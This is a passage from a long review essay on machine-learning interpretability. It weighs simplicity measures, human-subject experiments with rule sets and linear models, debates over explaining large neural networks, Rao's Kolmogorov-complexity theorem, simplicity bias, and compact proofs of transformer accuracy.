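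where each $f_i$ can be a curve of almost any shape. Since no input changes the effect of another, a reader can plot the curves and study them one at a time. Another method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, makes the opposite compromise. It builds the function from straight pieces, which are simpler than arbitrary curves, but it can multiply pieces for different inputs together, so that inputs interact. When the method chooses between larger and smaller models, it penalises both the number of variables and the number of splits. Its measure of simplicity is thus a sum of two different quantities, and Räz finds no theoretical reason for weighting them one way rather than another.

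He concludes that a model becomes less interpretable as any of four things increases: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the complexity of each input's separate effect, and the complexity of the interactions between inputs. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so models can't be ranked in a single order from least to most interpretable. A small tree, for example, may have interactions between several inputs and still be easy to read.

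This supports only part of the case for complex models. It shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a model is interpretable, but size is one of the four dimensions, and Räz places deep neural networks at the least interpretable end of all four. He leaves open that people could come to understand such networks by combining several methods, much as they combine formulas and plots to understand additive models.

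### Whether readable symbols help

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the common view that models built from logic or probability are more interpretable than neural networks because their parts have names. He considers a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but its mathematics would be the same if random strings replaced the words, or if it described how room temperature and exercise affect sleep.

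Wentworth treats interpretability as the problem of matching a model's internal parts to things in the world, which labels don't solve. A variable called "tree" may not track trees, and checking whether it does is the same kind of task as checking whether a neuron in a network responds to trees. He adds that unlabelled networks at least make people's ignorance obvious. This is a useful warning about decomposability, because an intuitive name can make a part seem to have an intuitive meaning that it lacks.

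The replies to the post mostly accept this point but reject the title, and two of them attribute much of the difficulty of interpreting a model to its size. One commenter imagines a problem that a probabilistic model solves with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network solves with 5,000. The probabilistic model is then clearly more interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is interpretable, and the comparison hardly matters. The commenter proposes a more modest title, saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. Another reply to Wentworth grants that networks may be only somewhat harder to interpret than probabilistic models of equal complexity, but points out that better hardware and algorithms now let people produce enormously complex networks.

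Another objection is that it would be major progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on a large web of variables, even if researchers couldn't say what the variables meant. Someone who builds a probabilistic model knows its structure and inference method from the start. Wentworth said he at least partly accepted this argument.

Other commenters thought the relevant difference was between designing a model and learning one. When engineers choose what each variable means and write the rules to match, the labels are usually right. One commenter answered the suggestion that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful by listing the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz. There might be no one who understands the whole of any of these, but people can find the part that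 deals with shadows or air travel, read it and change it.

These programs are probably the best examples of complex systems that people can interpret, though they completely fail Lipton's test of simulatability. People can interpret them because their programmers divided the work into parts they could understand and kept the connections between the parts manageable. Training a neural network does not enforce this structure, and some of the commenters doubted that a program learned automatically from data, on the scale needed to model the whole world, would have it.

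### Chunks and expertise

How much a reader can take in at once depends partly on chunking, in which a person recodes several items as one familiar unit. Someone who sees the years 1776, 1945 and 2001 in the digits 177619452001 has three items to take in instead of twelve. Popowski and colleagues base their condition of compactness on this idea. They cite a study by Chase and Simon (1973), in which expert chess players were better than novices at reconstructing boards they had seen only briefly. An expert sees familiar groups of pieces, while a novice may try to memorise each piece separately.

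If human memory holds a fixed number of chunks, larger chunks raise Lipton's limit by letting a reader contemplate a larger model at once. A doctor might read a rule with eight symptoms as a rule about one disease. Chunks are less useful for stepping through calculations, since expertise in medicine or chess doesn't make anyone multiply faster. They save this work only when the reader recognises the whole calculation as something familiar. For example, someone who recognises the model with 10,000 equal weights as an average can see immediately that raising one input by 100 raises the output by 0.01.

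A familiar chunk can also give people the wrong idea of how a model works. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% still believed that it used them. People expect a social media feed to use these signals, and participants often kept that expectation through ten rounds of corrective feedback. Fitting a model to readers' existing concepts is therefore risky when the model works in an unfamiliar way.

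In such cases the alternative is to teach readers a new concept. Schut and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games. They searched its activations for directions that seemed to represent concepts, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that appeared to go beyond what human games contain. Four leading grandmasters attempted chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then all did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

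The study had only four players, and practice may account for some of their improvement. Still, the result suggests that people can learn concepts from a network that they didn't already have. The grandmasters learned a few of AlphaZero's ideas without having to follow its calculations, as they might have learned from a stronger human player. But they had decades of training, and a beginner shown the same positions would probably have seen only the individual pieces.

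## Whether people understand simpler models and explanations better

Schut and colleagues judged their explanations by whether four grandmasters solved more chess puzzles afterwards. Researchers who study simplicity have mostly used larger groups of people and much smaller models. Some asked people to predict a model's output on a new input, which is called forward simulation. Others timed people, checked whether they corrected the model's mistakes, or asked what they liked. A simpler model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

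Forward simulation comes closest to Lipton's simulatability, and speed matters because his definition requires a person to finish in reasonable time. One practical reason for wanting an interpretable model is to correct its mistakes. Liking a model or an explanation doesn't make it interpretable in any of Lipton's senses.

### Longer rules and new concepts

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Participants read rules about an alien's tastes, facts about its situation and a recommended meal, then decided whether the meal fitted the rules. For example, an alien might be sad on rainy weekends and, when sad, want either spices or both vegetables and candy. Inventing aliens kept participants from relying on what they already knew about food. A second version had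 the same logic but used symptoms and drugs. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) then recruited 900 people for a similar experiment and analysed the answers of 367. They added a forward simulation task, in which participants recommended a suitable meal themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which participants decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a meal.

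The table gives the change that the fitted trends imply over each range. In cells with two figures, one is from the food version and the other is from the medicine version.

| Change to the rules | Extra time, Narayanan and colleagues | Extra time, Lage and colleagues | Extra difficulty on a five-point scale, Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | 26–30 seconds | 8–9 seconds | 0.4 |
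| From 2 to 5 terms in each conclusion | 4–5 seconds | 5–7 seconds | 0.3 |
| From 1 to 5 new concepts | 18–34 seconds | 24 seconds | 0.7–1.0 |
| From 2 to 5 appearances of each relevant fact | 6–7 seconds | 3–6 seconds | 0.2 |

People generally took longer to use more complex rules, but how much longer depended on the kind of complexity. In the second experiment, each new concept added about six seconds and each new line about one second. Repeating the same facts had the least effect, and in that experiment its effect on time could easily have been due to chance. An algorithm that shortens rules by inventing new terms could therefore make them slower to use.

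Participants were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when the rules gave it a name, although both teams had expected the opposite. Chunking helps because the chunks are already familiar, whereas these names were new and sometimes arbitrary (in one rule set, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy"). In the second experiment, each name also appeared only twice, so learning it saved little reading. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. The results fit the idea that an explanation's structure and the meaning of its parts take separate effort to understand, since an unfamiliar name can shorten the rules while giving the reader more to interpret.

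Neither team found much effect on accuracy. In the first experiment the effects were small and went in both directions, and in the second none was statistically significant. However, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. In the second experiment they excluded about three people in five. They think many of these people were rushing to get paid, but some may have found even the practice rules too hard. The results therefore apply only to people who could already do the task.

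The type of question affected accuracy much more than the length of the rules did. In the part of the second experiment that varied length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a quarter of those for forward simulation in one version and less than a fifth in the other, even though guessing would get half of the counterfactual questions right. Slack and colleagues found a similar gap with small neural networks. A short model may therefore not be enough for a defence lawyer who wants to argue about what it would have predicted if the facts were different.

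Lage and colleagues call their decision sets explanations in this paper but models in the conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). Either word can be right, because a decision set can make decisions itself or approximate a neural network that makes them. The participants' task is the same in both cases.

### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues varied the number of features in a model separately from whether people could see its weights. They ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first, some participants had a model with two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights, and the rest saw only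 the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment except one unusual one, so almost all differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at forward simulation. Judging from the reported test statistics, their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', and roughly 1.0 lower in a second experiment with cheaper apartments. This is the clearest evidence here that a simple model is easier to simulate.

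But people who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output, behind even those who saw no weights. The model takes eight multiplications, or about eight seconds at one operation a second, so it passes Lipton's test even on a strict reading of "reasonable time". Participants could have calculated its predictions but seem to have estimated them instead. So a model can be simulatable even if its users don't simulate it. The weights may also have been confusing. The model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms to account for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, which a buyer could easily have taken for a mistake. The weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example is misleading for a similar reason.

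Being able to predict the model's output didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. On average, both groups would have done better by copying their model's predictions.

To test whether people could correct a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so both predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. Using a model with fewer features made no clear difference to how much people corrected it.

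The effect depended on the procedure. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. It returned in a fourth, which used only the two-feature model, but was not detectable among people who had read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information. Two weights seem unlikely to overload people, and they may simply have drawn attention to the calculation and away from the apartment. Either way, it makes sense to ask people for their own estimate first, or to warn them about unusual cases.

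Seeing the weights did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could tell that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit in much the same way. A readable model can help someone look for its weaknesses before it is used, and still distract someone who is deciding a single case. This complicates Rudin's argument, because the judges and doctors she has in mind often decide one case at a time. But the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and professionals who use the same model every day might learn what to look for.

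### Tables, trees and rules

A model's format matters as well as its size. In an experiment on credit scoring by Huysmans and others (2011), cited by Narayanan and colleagues, people preferred decision tables to other kinds of classifier and were more accurate with them. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. It can be longer than an equivalent tree, but a reader can look up a case without following any branches. The advantage may depend on the task, since an earlier study of games found that users preferred trees to tables.

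Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked people how understandable they found various models. They found trees more understandable than rules, and found complex models less understandable on at least one of the two datasets. Yet Lage and colleagues cite the study as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable. Both claims could be true of different comparisons in the study. The study is weak evidence for either claim, because people can call a model understandable without being able to use it.

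Kulesza and others (2013) give a stronger reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always better. They separately varied how complete and how accurate an explanation they gave to users of a recommendation system. Their study was qualitative, but it suggested that people needed a fairly complete explanation to form an accurate picture of the system. A short explanation may be easy to follow but leave out something people need to predict what the system will do.

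*What makes classification trees comprehensible* similarly argues that most learning algorithms don't account for comprehensibility, and that the rest usually reduce it to model size. Judging comprehensibility by size alone can produce trees too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

### Choosing between equally good solutions

In most of these comparisons, a simpler model also has less to describe. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Unpacking Interpretability* by comparing equally good answers to the same question. Their participants looked at ways to pack items of different sizes into bins to fit in as much as possible. Suppose the bins hold 12 and 8 and the items have sizes 8, 6, 4 and 2. One solution fills both bins by putting 8 and 4 in the large bin and 6 and 2 in the small one. Another also fills both, with 6, 4 and 2 in the large bin and 8 in the small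 one.

After solving some problems themselves, participants saw pairs of optimal solutions and chose the one that was easier to understand. The researchers analysed 1,668 choices by 73 people and tested three properties:

- **Agreement with a greedy rule.** The rule takes the largest bin first and keeps adding the largest item that still fits. In the example it produces the first solution.
- **Simple contents.** A bin counts as simpler if it holds few items and is nearly full or nearly empty.
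- **Visual order.** A display counts as simpler if it sorts the bins and items by size.

On each of the three measures, people tended to prefer the simpler solution. When two solutions were equal on all three, the model of people's choices predicted a 45% chance that they would pick the one on the right. Making that solution's display one standard deviation more disordered lowered the chance by 8.8 percentage points, and the same increase in its disagreement with the greedy rule lowered it by 7.6 points. The complexity of the bins' contents, which matches the ordinary sense of simplicity as having few parts, had the smallest effect, with the same increase lowering the chance by 5.7 points.

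The effect of the greedy rule fits the idea that a description is short when it uses something the reader already knows. Someone who knows the rule can remember the first solution as "largest first" instead of memorising where each item goes. Visual order, by contrast, is a property of the display. Sorting the bins and items by size makes a solution look simpler without changing it, so a designer can sometimes make a result easier to read just by rearranging how it is shown.

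Participants judged how easy solutions seemed to understand, and Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate understanding from a liking for neat displays. People did choose about 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference in agreement with the greedy rule, but the other two properties had no clear effect on speed. Although 64 of the 73 participants made consistent choices in a check for contradictions, the measured properties together explained only about 8% of the variation in choices, so most of what made a solution seem easy to understand remains unexplained. The study also provides no evidence about whether the solver that found the solutions was simple, since participants never saw how it worked.

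### Liking an explanation and understanding it

People sometimes prefer the explanations they perform better with. In the experiments with aliens, people generally rated an explanation as easier to use when they could answer quickly with it. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which may be why they liked the short rules.

In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow the model more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Narayanan and colleagues also describe a study by Bussone and others of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led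 people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

Tania Lombrozo (2007) measured the simplicity of an explanation by the number of causes it involves, and found that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. This preference can be reasonable. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease, which affects one person in 1,000, causes both. Two other diseases, which occur independently, cause one symptom each. If each of those affects one person in 50, only one person in 2,500 has both, so the single disease is the likelier explanation. But if each affects one person in 20, one person in 400 has both, and someone who always chose the single cause would be choosing the less likely explanation. Lombrozo found that clear evidence about probability could override people's preference for fewer causes.

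Zemla and colleagues found that people often rated more complex everyday explanations higher. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lombrozo's result. In the medical example, both explanations account for all the symptoms, so the extra cause adds nothing. But an everyday question, such as why a shop closed, may have several true answers, and an explanation that mentions the rent, a new competitor and the owner's illness covers more of them than one that mentions only the rent.

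Fürnkranz and colleagues (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked people which of two machine-learned rules seemed more plausible. They found no strong preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some subject areas. They discuss whether this could be due to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one, although extra detail can never make it more probable.

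But a preference for longer rules isn't necessarily a mistake. Adding a condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases, but its conclusion may be right more often in those cases. "Patients over 60 who smoke are at risk" covers fewer people than "patients over 60 are at risk", but may well be more accurate. A reader who prefers the longer rule could be responding to its greater accuracy or could find the added detail convincing. Asking which rule seems more plausible doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

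When comparing explanation methods, asking which one people prefer is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. People don't consistently prefer simplicity. Their preferences still matter because they may refuse to use a model whose explanations they find implausible, but that concerns acceptance rather than understanding.

### How far the results apply to neural networks

The experiments are useful mainly for showing that difficulties begin well below the limits in Lipton's argument. The decision sets had at most ten lines, apart from any that defined new concepts, and the linear models had at most eight features. Even so, people struggled with counterfactual questions about ten rules, and many of those who saw a model with eight weights apparently didn't work through it. The experiments aren't needed to show that people can't simulate a large network, since, as Lage and colleagues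 observe, nobody would expect a rule set with 5,000 lines to be as easy to follow as one with five.

The results are a better guide to explanations of neural networks than to the networks themselves, because reading five rules is much the same task whether the rules are the model or a summary of one. New concepts may be a particular problem, because methods such as sparse autoencoders describe a network in terms of features that are new to readers. If each unfamiliar feature took as long to absorb as each new concept about the aliens, an explanation with 15 of them would take an extra minute and a half. This estimate goes well beyond the five concepts in the experiment. Features with familiar meanings might also take much less time, and counting features would miss that difference.

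The results don't show that a larger network must be harder to predict. Participants in the alien experiments worked from written rules, so longer rules meant more reading. In the feed-ranking experiment, however, people learned from examples and never had to read a model's parameters.

Explanations of neural networks can also leave something out, a problem that these experiments excluded by design. The aliens' rules were correct by definition, and the weights that people saw were the ones that produced the apartment prices, so participants never had to work out whether an explanation was incomplete.

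## Whether a large network can be explained briefly without losing what matters

A short explanation of a neural network nearly always leaves something out, and some researchers think the missing part is usually what people most need to know.

### The case against brief explanations

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott question whether a large network can be explained briefly. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could perhaps have built a much smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,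 who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a good deal by identifying its main features, but they worry about the rare cases this leaves out. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the situations in which a system is dangerous.

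The argument about size is weaker than the argument about rare cases, because a short description can rely on what its reader already knows. In the feed-ranking experiment, "ranks posts by how factual they sound" described GPT-4o's ranking well enough for people to predict it in clear cases, but nobody could build the ranking from that sentence alone. So a model can have a short description even if no small model could do the same job. This doesn't answer the argument about rare cases, because knowing what sounds factual doesn't help a reader predict which posts GPT-4o will rate strangely.

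Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite earlier studies. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from such research have been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should get less money. The two examples support the narrower conclusion that a short explanation often covers fewer inputs than the researchers who found it expected.

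Some researchers would rather study higher-level representations, much as meteorologists study weather patterns without following every molecule. In representation engineering, they look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used this method to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. But a pattern that represents honesty is a very short description of a large model, so it could miss rare cases. The method is easier to justify as a way to control models than as a way to explain them, because researchers can test whether behaviour changed without explaining everything behind the change.

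Researchers who look for mechanisms agree that these models are complex systems. In an overview of circuit research on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerged without anyone designing them. Biologists can explain how a kidney filters blood without having a one-paragraph explanation of the whole animal. On this view, researchers can explain a network's behaviours separately and in part. This is a good reply to the argument about terabytes, but knowing how a mechanism normally works, in a kidney or a network, may not be enough to foresee a rare failure.

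### Rao's theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to prove that simple explanations must lose something. He treats a model as a function $f$ that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as another function $g$ that approximates it. He measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. His central theorem is that if

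$$K(g) < K(f) - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then $g$ and $f$ give different outputs on at least one input. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that $g$ is simpler than $f$ by more than $c$ bits, but that the two agree on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for $g$ also computes $f$.
3. So the shortest program for $f$ is no longer than $K(g)$.
4. This contradicts the assumption that $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)-c$.

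The proof is correct, but it does little more than apply the definition. Two functions that agree everywhere are the same function, so they have the same shortest program. The constant isn't necessary if one measures both in the same language. Rudin made much the same point without the mathematics when she said an explanation that always matched a model would equal the model.

The theorem covers only explanations that give an output for every input, and many useful explanations don't. For example, "This model closes too few brackets when a list is long" is true of the model that Gao and colleagues studied, but it doesn't describe how the model completes a sentence. A collection of such statements can be accurate even if it could not replace the model.

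The theorem also doesn't establish how often a simple explanation is wrong. Suppose a network follows a simple rule on all but one of its $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible inputs. Identifying the exception takes about 30 bits, so the rule is simpler than the network. By the theorem, the rule must therefore be wrong on some input, but it is wrong on only one in about a billion.

Rao gives a minimum size for the error, which is the smallest distance between any of the model's outputs and a different possible output. For a classifier, this means only that the explanation gets at least one label wrong. For a model that predicts a continuous quantity such as a price, possible outputs can be arbitrarily close together, so the minimum is zero. The minimum also applies to the error on the worst input rather than the average error, and it stays the same no matter how simple the explanation is.

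This weakens his conclusion for regulators. He argues that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations, and negligible error, because the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows. But his minimum error doesn't grow with that gap, so his conclusion holds only if a single wrong answer anywhere counts as more than negligible.

Simple explanations do much worse when there is no pattern to find. Rao considers random functions that answer yes or no to each of $2^n$ inputs. His method of proof shows that, for nearly all of them, every explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. He claims this for explanations almost as long as the table, which can't be right. With 1,024 inputs, an explanation could list 768 of the answers and give the other 256 inputs whichever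 answer is more common among them. It would need about three quarters of the table, plus a short program to read it, and would be wrong about at most 128 inputs, or 12.5%. The weaker result still shows that brief explanations of patternless behaviour fail often, but a network with patternless behaviour could not do well on new data.

### Explanations for a limited range of inputs

People often need an explanation only for the inputs a model will actually receive, and a simpler explanation can be completely accurate for those inputs. Suppose a network returns the average of its inputs when they all lie between 0 and 100, and behaves erratically otherwise. For someone whose data stay in that range, "it returns the average" is always correct and much simpler than the network.

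One of Rao's lemmas would rule this out, because it states that an explanation simpler than the model always has a positive average error, even if some inputs never occur. The proof assumes that a short description of the model on the inputs that do occur would lead to a short description of the whole model. But the model's erratic behaviour on inputs that never occur could take any number of bits to describe. However, Hendrycks and Hiscott expect trouble on inputs outside the usual range.

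Rao's other results about limited inputs are more encouraging, though less so than they seem. If a model's output changes at a limited rate, a single number can describe the output to within a chosen error in a small enough neighbourhood of any input. That description is brief, but the reader learns only that the output stays about the same. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof relies on a program that returns the right number for each small region without storing those numbers, and he doesn't explain where the program would get them.

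He also considers data that vary in fewer independent ways than they have measurements. Suppose each case has 1,000 measurements, but these vary in only 10 independent ways. An explanation that divides each direction into ten and gives one answer per region then needs about $10^{10}$ regions instead of $10^{1{,}000}$. That is far fewer, but still too many for anyone to read.

### Short programs and readable ones

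The length of a network's weights and the code that runs them is an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. The true value can be much lower, as it is for the averaging model. That model is also a counterexample to another of Rao's claims, that keeping an explanation's worst error small requires a longer explanation as the number of inputs grows, for any function with a limited rate of change. The average of 10,000 inputs changes slowly, and one sentence explains it exactly. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody knows how far below the upper limit a given language model's complexity is.

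Even if someone found the shortest program that reproduces a network, it might not help them understand the network. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so a program containing the rules of chess, the training procedure and the random seed could in principle reproduce the finished network exactly. That program would be tiny compared with AlphaZero's millions of weights. Reading it would show how AlphaZero was trained, but not why it chooses one move over another. Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but AlphaZero's network would have low Kolmogorov complexity for its size and still take great effort to understand.

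An explanation can also be longer than the program it explains. A textbook that taught a grandmaster everything AlphaZero does would probably be much longer than this program. Rao's theorem applies only to explanations shorter than the shortest program, so it gives no reason to think such a book would contain a mistake. The pessimists' claim therefore depends on how complicated the behaviour of trained networks is and which parts of it brief explanations miss, which only measurements can settle.

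### How simple trained networks are

Large networks may be simpler than they look, because when several functions fit the training data, networks tend to learn a simple one. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have documented it since at least 2017. It helps explain why networks with far more parameters than they need can still do well on new data. The same bias can lead a network to learn a shortcut, such as identifying water birds by the water behind them.

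Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use two-part description length to predict when a network will give up a simple feature for a more complex one. For $N$ training examples, their ideal learner chooses the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. More data increases the second term but not the first, so a complex model becomes worthwhile once there are enough examples to repay its cost.

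Suppose a model that uses the background takes 100 bits and wastes half a bit per label, while one that uses the bird takes 1,100 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit per label. With 1,000 images, the background model takes fewer bits in total, 600 against 1,200. With 10,000 images, it takes more, 5,100 against 2,100. The learner should switch to the bird model at 2,500 images.

Marty and colleagues tested this idea by training networks to judge whether handwritten digits were smaller or greater than 5. The networks could use a digit's shape or its colour, which was easier to use but less reliable. Each picture also had a watermark from a set of random patterns, which could predict the answer well if a network had memorised them. The researchers trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then shuffled each feature separately to see which a network relied on. With more data, networks moved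 from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and actual dataset sizes at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976.

The theory assumes that a model uses one type of feature at a time, but the real networks switched gradually and often used a mixture. The researchers expect natural tasks, which have many overlapping clues, to fit the theory even less well. They also measure a feature's complexity by how much data a network needs to learn it, which may not match how hard the feature is for a person to understand.

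If the account applies to language models, which is uncertain, it gives the pessimists some support. Developers train these models on so much text that many complicated features would be worth the added complexity, even if each improves predictions only slightly. Simplicity bias would make the models simpler than their size suggests, but not necessarily simple enough to explain in a paragraph. The experiments also give a reason not to hope for the simplest possible network, because the networks with the simplest rule classified digits by their colour.

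### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran an early test of what is lost when a model is simplified. They trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, then simplified the attention head that finds the bracket to be closed. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read by comparing a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with a list for each earlier token, called a key.

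One method of simplifying the head used singular value decomposition to keep only the few directions along which keys and queries varied most. Researchers often do this to plot a network's activations and look for patterns. Friedman and colleagues instead put the simplified keys and queries back into the network and compared its predictions with the original ones.

On new sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network needed only four dimensions to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The analysis suggests that the simplified version kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed in harder cases. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have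 underestimated the original.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the head read only the token it had given the most attention, instead of a weighted mixture. The simplified version matched the original well on unfamiliar arrangements, but it did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% of the brackets right. An explanation based on this version would have hidden some of the network's failures. A simplified version that passes one test on unfamiliar inputs may therefore fail another.

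Larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code showed a similar gap. It was most striking for an attention head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. The researchers reduced the head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 and looked at repeated words that the original network had predicted correctly. The simplified network made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in programming languages it had not seen. Simplification did less damage to predictions of spaces and common keywords, probably because nearby characters were enough to predict them. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code.

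These results support the argument about edge cases, at least for explanations based on ordinary examples. The directions with the most variation in the training data are not always the ones that matter most for unusual inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unusual examples when simplifying could help, but that the method may still miss important features that a network represents weakly. Their networks were small, and they simplified one component at a time. They thought simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

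### What a short proof can guarantee

Tests like these cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer had to carry out.

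Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned a simple method. Their single attention head gave about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copied whatever it attended to. The order of the four numbers made almost no difference.

The simplest proof ignores this method and runs the network on all $64^4$ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof relies on the network doing its work in separate parts and on order hardly mattering. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is then right about all the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the full sequence. Still shorter proofs use the pattern of attention to treat all numbers well below the largest as a group, and assume the worst about what the network copies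 from them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free parameters left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | $2^{47}$, about 141 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with operations and parameters rounded to the nearest power of two. At one operation a second, a person would need about 4.5 million years for the longest proof, just over a year for the middle one and 24 days for the shortest. The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the longest, yet its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Moving from the middle proof to the shortest lowers the guarantee by another 25 points and makes the proof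 only 16 times shorter.

The networks are right 99.9% of the time, whichever proof one uses, so "it returns the largest number" is an excellent short explanation of what they do. The shorter proofs are less able to show, without checking every case, that this explanation is accurate. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the network does, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to rule out rare failures.

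The guarantee depends on how well the explanation fits the network as well as on the proof's length. Some of the short proofs treat a matrix of attention scores as if it contained a single pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks that came closer to this pattern. In later work on networks that learned an algebraic task, Wu and others (2025) used a more detailed explanation to obtain a better guarantee without making the proof longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use this method to assess explanations found in other ways, as long as those explanations describe causes and mechanisms.

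The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. When they replaced several matrices with simple approximations, each one introduced a small error. They had no explanation of how these errors combined, so their proof had to cover the worst possible combination. The resulting limit on total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues speculate that there may often be no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, some facts about networks have no brief proof, though people could still establish them by testing or by less strict arguments about what typically happens.

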